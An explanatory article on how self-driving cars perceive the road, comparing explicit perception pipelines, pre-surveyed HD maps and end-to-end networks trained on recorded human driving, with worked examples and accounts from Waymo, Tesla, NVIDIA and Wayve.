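# Learning from driving data versus explicit perception in self-driving cars

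## What a self-driving car has to work out

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose computers do some or all of the work of a human driver. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers, lists that work as steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. The standard does not include choosing the destination.

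Much of the disagreement among engineers is about how the car should perceive its surroundings. Some expect a computer trained on enough recorded human driving to steer correctly past whatever lies in the road without first describing it. Others hold that a safe car needs to produce such a description, in a form that engineers can check. Still others survey the road in advance, so that the car has less to work out while driving.

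### One scene in four steps

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street. Forty metres ahead, a motorcycle is on its side in the lane, with its rider lying next to it. In the classical design, software handles this in four steps. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes these steps, then argues that the industry is moving away from this design.

Perception means working out from sensor readings what is around the car, where it is and how it moves. The input is mainly camera images, which are grids of millions of colour values with no labels for the objects they show. The output is a short list, which here might include a stationary motorcycle 40 metres ahead, a person lying still just to its left, a van approaching in the opposite lane, and the edges of both lanes. Engineers call perception explicit when it produces a list like this that people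 and other software can read and check. The car also needs to know its own position, which software often finds by matching sensor readings against an HD map. This map is made in advance, is accurate to centimetres, and records lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. It doesn't include the rider, so the car has to detect the rider from its sensor readings.

Prediction uses the list, and the recent movements of everything on it, to forecast where each road user will be over the next several seconds. The van will probably keep coming. The fallen rider may lie still, or get up and stagger towards the kerb. Labels matter a good deal, because if perception has labelled the rider as a bin bag, the sensible forecast is that it will not move.

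Planning uses the list, the forecasts and the route to produce a trajectory, which is a series of positions with a time for each. The trajectory might have the car stop short, or wait for the van to pass and then go round. Control turns the trajectory into steering, brake and accelerator commands, and corrects them many times a second as the car strays from the planned path.

At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second. A hard stop on dry asphalt, at 7 m/s², takes 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 14 metres. If the car has 40 metres to stop, that leaves 26 metres, a little under two seconds, for the first three steps to produce a decision to brake. On a wet road, where the car brakes at 4 m/s², that time falls to about 1.1 seconds.

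Each step uses the output of the step before it, so an early error carries into later steps. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated run of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned accordingly, but then lost the detection for a few frames, and the planner computed a new path as if the pedestrian were not there. By the time Apollo detected the pedestrian again, it was too late to avoid the collision.

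Something close to the motorcycle scene happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car braked hard but still hit her. The software then classified the impact as a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging her along. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes an investigation by the engineering firm Exponent, which found that a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked her. The sensors were working, so the failure was in how the software interpreted their data.

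FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on video* describes a fall that ended better, in which a driverless car from Waymo, Google's sister company, swerved to avoid someone who had fallen off a scooter into the road. A Waymo chief executive had posted the clip, so it is evidence that a driverless car can avoid a fallen rider, but not of how often one does.

### Why perception from cameras is hard

Cars can carry three main kinds of sensor. Lidar measures distance directly by timing reflected laser pulses. Radar measures distance with radio waves, and it also measures speed and works through rain and fog. Cameras capture details the other two miss, such as the wording of a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the sensors' roles this way. Waymo uses all three and has an interest in concluding that everyone should, but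 its description of what each one measures is not in dispute.

A camera records the direction light comes from but not the distance it has travelled. An object of height H at distance Z makes an image of height h = fH/Z, where f is a constant of the camera. If f is 1,000 pixels, a person lying down, 40 centimetres high and 40 metres away, fills ten pixels from top to bottom, and so does an 80-centimetre object at 80 metres. To estimate Z, software needs other information, such as the usual size of such objects, the point where the object meets the road, the difference between two cameras' views, or the rate at which the image grows as the car approaches. All of these can mislead. If software relied on height alone and mistook the person lying down for a standing adult 1.7 metres tall, it would estimate the distance as 170 metres. Even with the correct height, an error of one pixel would shift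 the estimate by about four metres.

The motorcycle may also cover part of the rider. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) measured how often pedestrian detectors miss people when one of their joints is hidden. Hiding any joint raised the miss rate, by an average of 21.1 percentage points for ankles, knees and hips, 12.2 for arms and shoulders, and 4.7 for the head. A rider whose legs are under the motorcycle is in the group with the largest increase. The study tested research detectors, not the software of any commercial car, so the figures are better evidence that hiding joints raises the miss rate than of how much it does so on the road.

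A self-driving car also has to cope with changing light. *Savvy* (2024), a proposal for a safer vehicle design, includes Tesla's explanation that a car crashed with a truck because its camera failed to pick out "white colour against a brightly lit sky". Radar detected the truck, but the system classified it as an overhead road sign and discarded the reading to avoid unnecessary braking, so the second sensor did not prevent the crash.

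A self-driving car also has to identify the objects it finds. A conventional detector sorts them into classes that engineers chose in advance, but no list can cover everything that might lie on a road. *PPD* (2023), a collection of fisheye images for training cars to detect people in car parks, covers standing, sitting, squatting and bending over. It also has a separate set for people lying down, "the most dangerous cases", which its designers had to anticipate. Vision-language models, which are networks trained on images and text that can describe a scene in words, need no fixed list of classes, but they also make mistakes. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a general-purpose model not built for driving was shown dashcam frames of a motorcycle hitting a suddenly opened car door and described a car running a red light.

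### How a network learns from examples

Nearly all of this software now relies on neural networks. A network is a long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image into an output. Training starts with examples, each pairing an input with the output engineers want, called the target. For each example, the computer calculates a loss, a number that is large when the network's output is far from the target.

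Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.3 that a patch of image contains a person, and the target is "person". A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here 1.20. A small change to the weights that raised the probability to 0.4 would lower the loss to 0.92. Backpropagation finds such changes by working backwards from the output to compute, for each weight w, how fast the loss L would rise if w rose. The computer then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this over many examples.

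The two approaches use the same training procedure but different targets. For a perception network, people typically draw boxes around the objects in each image and label them, which is slow and expensive. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations, so the target is the path the driver took over the next few seconds, which the car records at almost no cost. In the motorcycle scene, the target would be a curve around the rider, and nobody would have to label the rider as a person. But the curve alone does not determine which parts of the image the network relies on to reproduce it, because a wet patch or a slowing car ahead might predict the same curve.

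### Modular and end-to-end systems

In a modular system, engineers build or train each step separately, with its own measure of success. When such a car fails, they can check whether the rider is missing from the list of detected objects. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawback of this separation as a problem of interfaces. Perception may score well on measures that have little to do with driving. A simple detection score, for example, penalises a missed parked car in a side street as heavily as a missed rider in the lane. The planner also cannot use anything the list leaves out, such as petrol spreading from the motorcycle's tank.

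An end-to-end system is one that engineers train as a whole, using errors in the final driving decision to adjust every part back to the sensor input. It may be one network or several modules. Many current end-to-end systems still produce objects, lanes or maps of occupied space along the way. For this reason, Guan and colleagues reject the common understanding of the term, a single network that turns pixels into steering and contains nothing anyone could read, as a general definition, though some early systems were like that. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which training errors pass all the way back, and which also outputs objects and road layout for a separate safety check. A company can therefore adopt end-to-end training and keep explicit perception.

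Joint training also has drawbacks. According to Guan and colleagues, failures are harder to trace to a component, and the network may learn shortcuts, such as relying on the car's speed and past path while making little use of the images.

### Levels, tests and the long tail

How good a car's perception must be depends on who has to act when it fails. SAE's standard grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. Level 2 is driver assistance, in which the system steers and controls speed but a human must supervise at all times. Level 4 is driverless operation within set limits, such as area, speed or weather. No human has to watch the road, and the system must bring the car to a stable stop if something breaks. If a Level 2 system fails to detect the fallen rider, the driver is expected to brake, but a Level 4 system has no driver to rely on. The level applies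 to the feature in use, not the vehicle, and depends on the role the manufacturer designed it for, not on how well it performs. A Level 2 feature that drives for hours without help is therefore still Level 2.

One of the two ways developers test driving software is an open-loop test, which compares a system's planned path with a recording, without letting the system's actions change what happens next. The usual score is the average distance between the planned and recorded positions. The test is easy to run and repeat, but the score can be badly misleading. If the recorded driver went round the rider and the system plans to stop, the score is poor even though stopping was safe. A path 30 centimetres closer to the rider than the recorded one scores very well, but may run over the rider's hand. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *WOD-E2E* that on nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving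 recordings, extending the car's past motion gives strong results without any camera images.

In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change the scene it has to handle next. If the car drifts, it must recover, and if it brakes, the traffic behind must react. Most of this testing is done in simulation, where the weakness is that simulated images and road users may not closely resemble real ones.

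Either kind of test is only as good as the situations in it, and the ones that matter most are rare. The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together cause much of the danger. Xu and colleagues at Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for unusual scenes, such as animals or furniture on the road, difficult construction zones and sudden cut-ins. Their automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers then cut that to roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03%. The search relied partly on labels from existing perception software, so it could have missed scenes that the software misread.

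Some events are far rarer. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If so, logs the size of Waymo's would most likely contain no example. Developers also cannot easily collect examples, because accidents and near-misses endanger people and are hard to stage, as *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025) points out.

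Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* contrasts Waymo with Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, which favour a single network from sensors to steering. Under either approach, a car that reliably steers round a fallen rider must respond differently to a lane with a rider in it and a lane without one. The companies disagree about whether that response has to pass through a representation that engineers can read, and whether recordings of ordinary driving are enough to teach it when the rider, the motorcycle and the light are all unfamiliar. The broader question is whether enough recorded driving can replace explicit perception or only changes how a car learns to perceive.

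## The view that the road can be recorded in advance

One early argument for replacing perception with data relied on maps. From 2009, engineers at Google, whose car project later became Waymo, had people drive and survey each street before a car drove itself there. Most of what a driver has to notice on a street stays the same from day to day, so software with a good enough survey does not have to find the kerbs, lane lines and signals again on every trip.

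Edge (2013), in *ELC*, reports a talk in which Andrew Chatham, the project's mapping lead, placed this plan between two older ones. A car that carries all the intelligence must be ready for anything, so it tends to drive slowly and cautiously. Putting the intelligence in the road allows simpler cars, but nobody wants to pay for smart roads before there are cars to use them. Google's compromise was "virtual infrastructure", a smart road that exists only as data in the car. Chatham said the general problem of computer vision was hard and still unsolved, but Google's car did not need a solution. Its cameras only had to find things that people also rely on, such as traffic lights, which have known shapes and sizes and likely positions.

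Alexis Madrigal brought the argument to general readers in *The Atlantic* in May 2014. In passages quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google "Mapping" Real World With Incredible Precision For Self-Driving Cars*, Madrigal attributed Google's success to cars that "aren't forced to process an entire scene from scratch". Chatham told Madrigal that a map was any geographic information that Google could give the car beforehand to make its job easier. This included the height of each traffic signal, the position of each kerb, and facts that no sensor can pick up, such as the speed limit on a street without a sign.

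Economists who study automation call this kind of strategy environmental control. Engineers simplify a machine's surroundings so that it can work without human flexibility, as they do on assembly lines and in warehouses where robots carry whole shelves to human pickers and never have to grasp an unfamiliar object. Google left the street as it was and simplified the car's task instead. On this reading, the car was more like a train than a human driver, because it could go only where engineers had prepared the route.

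### Finding the car on the map

A car can use a detailed map only if it can locate itself on it. Chatham put the error of GPS at 5 metres on a good day and 30 at other times, enough to place the car in the wrong lane or on the pavement. *Robust Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments Using Probabilistic Maps*, presented by Levinson and Thrun in 2010, describes a method they developed at Stanford that reduces this error by matching lidar readings to the map.

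A survey car first drives the street with a lidar that returns about a million points a second. The lidar also measures each point's brightness, which is the strength of its infrared reflection. Road markings show up because paint and asphalt reflect differently, and shadows don't affect the readings because the laser supplies its own light. Software divides the ground into cells 15 centimetres square and stores the average brightness of each cell and how much its readings varied.

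When the car later drives itself, it builds the same kind of grid from its latest scans. The software then tries laying this grid on the map at every offset within a few metres of the GPS position, in steps of 15 centimetres, and scores each offset (x, y):

P(x, y) ∝ G(x, y) · B(x, y) · ∏ [exp(−(m − z)² / 2(σₘ + σ_z)²)]^α

Here m and z are the brightness of a cell in the map and in the new grid, σₘ and σ_z are their standard deviations, and the product runs over all the cells. G falls as the offset moves away from the GPS position. B is the estimate from a moment before, blurred a little to allow for drift. The exponent α is less than 1 because the readings are not fully independent, and multiplying them as if they were would overstate the certainty of the estimate.

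The method works in traffic because the map stores how much the brightness of each cell varied. Suppose the map has a brightness of 80 for some cell and the new scan gives 100. If the two standard deviations add up to 10, the bracket comes to exp(−2), or 0.14, and counts heavily against that offset. If cars kept passing over the cell during the survey and the sum is 40, the bracket comes to 0.88 and the mismatch hardly matters. An earlier version by Levinson, Montemerlo and Thrun (2007), in *Map-Based Precision Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments*, already reached errors of around 10 centimetres, but it had to accept or reject each reading outright. The newer method kept errors in the same range, and Levinson and Thrun's car used it to drive itself for hundreds of miles in dense traffic on narrow city streets where earlier methods had failed.

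### Removing the background and finding the light

Once the software has the car's position, it can convert every lidar point to map coordinates. It can then set aside as background any points that fall on the mapped road surface or on a mapped wall or tree, which leaves the points from things that were not there during the survey.

When the fallen motorcyclist is 40 metres ahead, subtracting the map leaves a cluster of points rising about 40 centimetres above the mapped road. An error of 0.2 degrees in the car's heading moves points at that distance sideways by 14 centimetres, so the software has to tolerate small mismatches along kerbs and walls. Subtraction shows that something of a certain size is in the lane, but does not identify it as a person.

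For traffic lights, the software has to use the cameras. *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (Fairfield and Urmson, 2011) describes Google's approach, in which the map is used to predict where each light should appear in the image. If a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a light 0.3 metres wide and 60 metres away spans 2,000 × 0.3 ÷ 60, or 10 pixels, by the formula h = fH/Z from the previous section, applied to width. If the car's estimated position is off by 0.1 metres to one side, the predicted place shifts by about 3 pixels. A heading error of 0.2 degrees shifts it by another 7.

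A patch 60 pixels square, centred on the prediction, therefore leaves a margin of 25 pixels on either side of the light, more than twice the combined error. It also fits the whole housing, which is about a metre tall, or about 33 pixels. The patch covers less than 0.2% of a two-million-pixel image. With GPS alone, which has an error of 5 metres, the software would have to search a patch about 340 pixels wide, which might contain several other lights or a row of brake lamps.

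In *Exploiting 3D Semantic Scene Priors for Online Traffic Light Interpretation*, Barnes, Maddern and Posner (2015) measured how much this helps. They recorded more than 30 kilometres of road around Oxford, containing 102 traffic lights, and marked each light on a map by hand. Their detector scored each candidate patch by how much it resembled a traffic light, then weighted the score by how near the patch was to a mapped light. They repeated the test with simulated positioning errors typical of equipment ranging from a £35 GPS receiver to a £100,000 inertial system.

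The map raised precision, the share of detections that were real traffic lights, by up to 40% over a search of the whole image, and cut computing time about tenfold. With a positioning uncertainty of around 0.6 metres, the detector did about as well as with the best positioning system tested. These gains came from a fairly simple 2015 detector, and a modern network that makes fewer false detections without a map would have less to gain.

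The map also records which lanes each light controls, which may be unclear from the image alone at a complicated junction. But it cannot supply the light's appearance. Waymo's *Getting the green light in Austin* (2016) describes how the team, while preparing to test in Texas, noticed that most lights there hung horizontally and were dimmer than those at home in Mountain View. The survey would have given the lights' exact positions, but the team still had to collect new images of them and add these to its existing millions of examples. Barnes and colleagues had a similar problem on a smaller scale, when precision in reading the lights' colour fell by about 10% on the same route in afternoon light.

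### What a survey leaves out

By 2014 Google had dealt with much of the fixed scene, and nearly all its remaining difficulties were with things that no advance survey could record. Wei (2014), in *Moravec's Paradox and self-driving cars*, quotes the journalist Lee Gomes's interviews with Chris Urmson, who led the project. The software detected pedestrians as moving columns of pixels, so it would not have recognised a police officer at the roadside waving for traffic to stop. It could not tell a rock from a crumpled piece of paper and steered around both. It could not detect potholes, or an open manhole unless someone had put cones around it.

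That list is twelve years old, and perception has improved greatly since, but the division of labour between the survey and live perception follows from the method. With a survey, the software no longer has to perceive what stays the same from day to day, but it must still perceive what changes, which includes most of the long tail. The fallen rider is as hard to recognise on a mapped street as on an unmapped one, though the software has more computing time available for it.

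A map can still help the software predict what moving things will do. In an example from Waymo (2020), the map shows a stop sign on a side street, so the software can treat a car approaching too fast to stop as a danger early on. Mapping also distinguishes driveways, from which a car may emerge, from similar-looking shop shutters with a dropped kerb in front.

The same post describes the Fashion District of Los Angeles, where hundreds of mannequins stand on the pavement outside the shops. A survey could in principle store the position of each one, but shopkeepers move them, and a shopper may stand where a mannequin stood yesterday. The car therefore still has to recognise people. Waymo also used what its mapping cars encountered as examples to train its perception and prediction models.

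### When the map is wrong

A street can change between the survey and the drive, usually because of roadworks. Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's project, argues in *Robocars driving when the map is wrong*, a post on his blog Brad Ideas, that critics misjudge the danger. He points out that sensor readings always differ from the map because they include every other car and pedestrian, which the software already has to avoid. The software will not run over a traffic cone just because the map doesn't show it, but deciding where to drive instead is the hard part.

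He is right about cones, but some changes put nothing in the way. In *Hands-Off Training*, a 2011 Scientific American article, Urmson described one that would probably have confused Google's car at the time: the road stays the same, but the authorities repaint the lanes half a lane to the left. Good localisation makes this case worse, if anything. Levinson and Thrun set a minimum for the combined standard deviation so that a partly outdated map would not throw off the position estimate. The buildings and kerbs still match the map, so the car finds its position to within 10 centimetres and then steers accurately down the middle of the old lane.

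The software has to detect when the stored map and the live sensor data disagree, and decide which to use. Waymo wrote in 2020 that its cars compare the two, reroute where the road has changed, and share the change with the rest of the fleet in real time. Lasting changes, such as a new crosswalk, are added to the map, in some cases after the mapping team checks them. This is the company's own account, and it gives no rate of missed changes or false alarms. Sharing also doesn't help the first car to reach a changed road.

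By 2026 Waymo was describing its maps as a "prior", one more input alongside the sensors, which it found most useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads. In probability, a prior is a belief held before seeing new evidence. Suppose the map is out of date at one junction in a thousand on a given day, and the camera detects a lane line half a lane from its mapped position. If such a mismatch is 50 times as likely where the road has changed as where it has not, the chance that the map is wrong rises from 0.1% to about 5%, so the mapped line is still more likely to be correct. If the lidar then detects a row of cones, and that evidence is independent and just as strong, the chance rises to about 71%.

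The numbers are invented, and a neural network may combine the two sources without computing any odds, but the trade-off remains. Software that trusts the map too much will follow old lanes into a work site, while software that lets every stray reading override the map gets little benefit from having one. Treating the map this way also gives up part of the 2013 argument, because the car now has to perceive lanes and lights well enough to override the survey.

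### Leonard's objection

John Leonard, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was on the team that came fourth in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles run by the US defence research agency DARPA. He told Scientific American that he admired what Google's cars could do. But Google built the maps in advance and had people pick out the stop signs, street lights and crosswalks, which he thought was very different from "turning a robot loose autonomously in the world with very little prior information". His own research was on simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which a vehicle builds the map while it drives.

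This is a fair remark about robotics, and Urmson hardly disputed it. In the same article, he described pre-mapping as a way to "bootstrap some common sense into the car". The remark doesn't necessarily count against the car's safety, since passengers have little reason to care whether the software detected a stop sign or looked it up on a map.

Leonard's other point matters more for safety. In the 1990s, a team crossed the United States in a car that steered itself for 98.2% of the way, and he thought no amount of pre-mapping would prepare a car for the remaining 1.8%. His example was a badly secured box that falls onto the road just ahead. The car must instantly decide whether to drive through it or swerve, which may be worse. A map can show the width of the next lane, but not what is in the box or who is in that lane.

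Waymo has since driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, using maps throughout, so surveying the road first was workable. But its perception system also changed greatly over those years, so the mileage doesn't show how much the maps contributed. Leonard was right that the answer about the box would have to come from something other than the map.

### The cost of mapping, and driving without it

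The other objection was economic. MacDailyNews' *Apple vs. Google in self-driving cars* (2015) quotes a Reuters report that called Google's maps expensive and said other companies might struggle to match them. Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University said in the report that the approach made sense for a company with Google's resources but was not required. Templeton thought the worry was exaggerated. He wrote that mapping a road takes a few drives along it and some medium-skilled labour, which costs very little compared with building or maintaining the road.

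That comparison is true but of limited use, because car companies do not pay for the roads. They care about how many paid journeys share the cost of each mapped mile. A robotaxi company works in chosen cities, where its cars use the same streets all day. A company that sells cars to the public needs its software to work wherever buyers drive, including lanes that a few of its cars use each month. Those lanes need re-surveying too.

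Tesla is in the second position. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, argued against HD maps at a 2020 workshop, as described in Electrek's *Tesla admits its approach to self-driving is harder* (2020). He said cars that use such maps are "on rails", whereas Tesla's software approaches every intersection as if for the first time. He conceded that this was a much harder problem, but said a solution could go out to millions of cars at once. Lidar maps on that scale would be extremely expensive to build and maintain, he argued, and detecting changes would be extremely difficult.

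Cars that do without HD maps can still use simpler ones. According to Karpathy, Tesla built its own maps and combined them with camera data, but they were not accurate to the centimetre and the cars could not rely on them to steer. Even developers who hope to drive without a map want a basic navigation map, as Robohub points out, because a car still has to choose a route and decide what to do at each junction.

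Chatham's technical reason in 2013, that computer vision was unsolved, had weakened a good deal by then. In *Tesla "full" self driving beta is out, I talk about it*, on the blog Brad Ideas, Templeton judged that Tesla's 2020 test software for city streets did slightly better than Google's car had in 2010. Tesla used only cameras and minimal maps, while Google had used detailed maps and lidar. He credited the decade's progress in neural networks. This was one informed person's impression. Cameras and neural networks could now do much of what the map had done, but the software still made mistakes that a driver had to correct, so it was not yet reliable enough for a car with nobody watching the road.

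## The view that a car can learn to drive from recorded driving

Without a detailed map, software has to work out almost everything from the cameras. For some years, Tesla's software explicitly identified the vehicles and road edges around the car and passed them to separate planning software. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, said in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), that the system "no longer is doing explicit perception". He said one large network now takes in camera video and produces the car's next action.

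Engineers who hold this view agree that a car has to respond to what is around it, including a rider lying in its lane. But they don't think people have to choose in advance which image features the network should respond to, or make the network report them. They expect training to find those features if it includes enough examples of people driving well.

### ALVINN and PilotNet

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. According to his paper *ALVINN* (1989), the network received a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a still coarser image from a laser range finder, and one number indicating whether the road had just been lighter or darker than its surroundings. These inputs fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 45 outputs, one for each direction from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered in the direction with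 the highest output.

Pomerleau thought collecting enough varied photographs of roads would be too laborious, so he trained this first version on 1,200 artificial road images, for which a program could calculate the right turn. The network then steered the van along a 400-metre path through woods on the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre a second. Another team's hand-written program had covered the same course at twice the speed, though on a faster computer. ALVINN mainly saved labour, since training took half an hour, while the university's vision groups had spent many months writing and tuning software that drove about as well.

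Pomerleau concluded that the training data, not the programmer, determined which features of the image mattered. The intermediate units came to respond to a whole road in a particular position when every training road had the same width, but to a single edge when the widths varied. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a later version learned from real driving, taking under five minutes to copy a person at the wheel of the van.

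The chip company NVIDIA took up the method about a quarter of a century later, with a system it later named PilotNet. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, recorded about 72 hours of human driving, mostly in New Jersey. They trained a network of 250,000 weights to turn the image from one forward camera into a steering command. The target was 1/r, where r is the radius of the driver's turn in metres, so driving straight gave a target of zero.

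Good drivers rarely drift out of position, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to get back. Pomerleau had foreseen this problem. The NVIDIA team dealt with it by mounting an extra camera on each side of the car. The left camera's image looks like the view from a car that has drifted left, so they paired it with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. They simulated other shifts and rotations by warping the images.

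On a typical drive from the team's office, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns. If each human takeover counts as six seconds, as it did in the team's simulations, that means a takeover about every five minutes. The car also drove ten miles of divided highway with no takeover. More important for the theory, when given a picture of an unpaved road, the network's first layers detected the road's outline, although steering had been the only training signal.

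By mid-2020 PilotNet averaged about 500 km between takeovers on highways, up from about 10 km in its early versions, still with one camera and no map. But Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that training the network to copy the human driver's path, together with the warped images, had led to poor driving on the road. They trained it to follow the centre of the lane instead, which people marked by hand. They had also added lane boundaries to the network's outputs. The best result from this line of work therefore relied on people marking lanes for the network, which the original design was meant to avoid.

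### From lane-keeping to all of driving

In 2021 two groups proposed the same method for driving as a whole. One was at Wayve, a London company, where Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) wrote *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*. They thought perception was already good enough, writing that "we can perceive almost anything desired", but saw a weakness in deciding beforehand what to describe. A system with classes for pedestrians and cyclists, for example, may misinterpret a person walking with a bicycle. The planner then has to decide what to do from that description, using rules that break easily in unfamiliar conditions. Forecasting as a separate step also fails to capture how other drivers react to the car's own actions.

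The other group, Jain, Del Pero and colleagues, worked on self-driving at the ride-hailing company Lyft. Their paper *Autonomy 2.0* (2021) put more of the blame on the planner. A planner typically scores possible paths with a formula whose terms and weights engineers set by hand, and re-tuning it for a new city can take person-years. The group wanted to make every part of the system trainable from human driving, test it in a simulator also built from recordings, and collect those recordings cheaply on a large scale.

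Jain and colleagues estimated that capturing the long tail of rare situations would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving data, because American drivers have only about five crashes per million miles. The public datasets of the time held a few thousand miles. No company could afford to drive that far with its own test cars, so the data would have to come from ordinary cars with cheap sensors, probably cameras. They left open how much data would be enough and how a system should detect a situation that was new to it.

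Both groups proposed more than a neural network connected directly to the car's controls. Hawke and colleagues kept conventional control software to follow the planned path, and allowed for simple, readable safety checks against particular kinds of harm. Jain and colleagues wanted engineers to be able to convert the network's internal description of the scene into a readable form.

### How engineers build such a system

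The process is a cycle that starts with recording a person's driving. The car stores video, its speed and its path, and the path later serves as the training target.

Engineers then select clips, because most driving is repetitive. For PilotNet, Bojarski and colleagues kept only stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, and included extra curves so that the network would not simply learn to go straight. Tesla does the first sorting inside customers' cars, where software looks for scenes such as a school bus or a crossing fire engine, or for moments when events differ from the network's prediction. Wayve has no such fleet. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's autumn 2025 interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the company's recordings come from dashcams, vehicle fleets and manufacturers, and that Wayve searches them for anomalies and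 for situations its system handles badly.

The next step is training. Elluswamy describes a network that receives 30 seconds of video from seven or eight cameras, about two billion tokens (the small pieces into which software divides its input), and must produce about two tokens, the next steering and acceleration commands. With so much input, a network can easily learn to respond to coincidences. In his example, a network brakes because tree branches are shaking, when the driver it copied braked for something else. He considers finding the right causes one of the hardest parts of the work.

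A good open-loop score is not enough in testing before release. Elluswamy warned that open-loop results "might look amazing" and still not carry over to how the car drives. For closed-loop tests, NVIDIA's team warped recorded video to match the network's steering, and counted a failure whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. Tesla generates the video with a second network, which also lets engineers replay old failures. In one, the car had passed too close to someone walking a dog at night and the driver had taken over, but in the replay a newer version left more room.

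After release, engineers find where the cars fail, add similar scenes to the training data and retrain. NVIDIA did this on a small scale in Las Vegas while preparing a demonstration for a January 2017 trade show. The team had trained the car on the demonstration course during a rainy spell. It drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes when the fencing and banners around the course changed. New recordings and quick retraining fixed both problems, and hundreds of passengers rode without trouble. Changing the fencing and banners does not move the lanes, so the network had evidently been using the surroundings as well as the road.

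### Elluswamy's reasons

Elluswamy has explained Tesla's reasons in several talks, using the same example each time. A Tesla on a two-way road comes to a large puddle in its lane. It can only get around the puddle by using the oncoming lane, which cars should normally stay out of. But the road is visibly empty for a long way ahead, so going around is clearly the better choice.

Suppose an engineer writes a planner that adds up penalties to choose between driving through a puddle and going round it in the oncoming lane. With a penalty of 5 for the puddle and 20 for the oncoming lane, the car always drives through the water. If the lane penalty is cut to 3, the car always goes round, even just before the brow of a hill. So the lane penalty has to depend on how far ahead the road is visible. If going round takes four seconds at 30 km/h, and a car might come the other way at 50 km/h, the gap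 between them could shrink by 89 metres in that time, so the view must be clear for at least that distance. The engineer also has to allow for the depth of the water, a cyclist alongside it, and a parked van hiding a driveway.

A competent programmer could handle all this for one puddle, but Elluswamy's stronger point is that driving is full of such conflicts, and each new rule has to be balanced against the old ones. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he called them "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophical puzzle about choosing between two harms. He wrote that robots trained on human data learn values "aligned with what humans value".

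What a car learns from recorded driving depends on whose driving is in the training set. In his June 2026 talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy said the worst human drivers "do horrible things for no good reason". Kendall said Wayve can use its data to draw a clean line between helpfully assertive and unhelpfully aggressive driving. A person still makes a value judgement, but now about which drivers to copy.

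The next reason is the boundary between perception and planning, which Elluswamy calls ill-defined because nobody can list in advance everything a planner will need, and a list of objects usually discards how uncertain each detection was. In one of his clips, a car waits for chickens to cross a road, including a straggler. In another, the car backs up and goes round geese standing in the road. The two situations differ in small movements of the birds' legs. "What are we going to do, have a chicken leg detector," he asked in an earlier talk, also called *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (February 2026).

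A more serious clip shows a car ahead on a highway skidding towards the barrier, hitting it and bouncing back into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla was already braking at about 4 m/s² before the impact, while the other car was still moving out of its way. A planner that received only the car's position and direction might have had no reason to slow down. Tesla chose these clips, so they show what the system can do but not how often it does it. A modular system could also react early if its engineers had thought to give its forecasting software the other car's rate of rotation.

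Elluswamy also values predictable timing. The network does the same amount of calculation for each decision, and the car gets a new command about every 27 milliseconds. In modular software, the time each decision takes can vary with the scene.

### The bitter lesson

His broadest reason is that the method is "on the right side of the bitter lesson". The phrase refers to *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton found a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, but progress levelled off and general methods that could use far more computation overtook those programs. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, and search combined with self-play did the same in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical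 learning displaced hand-designed features.

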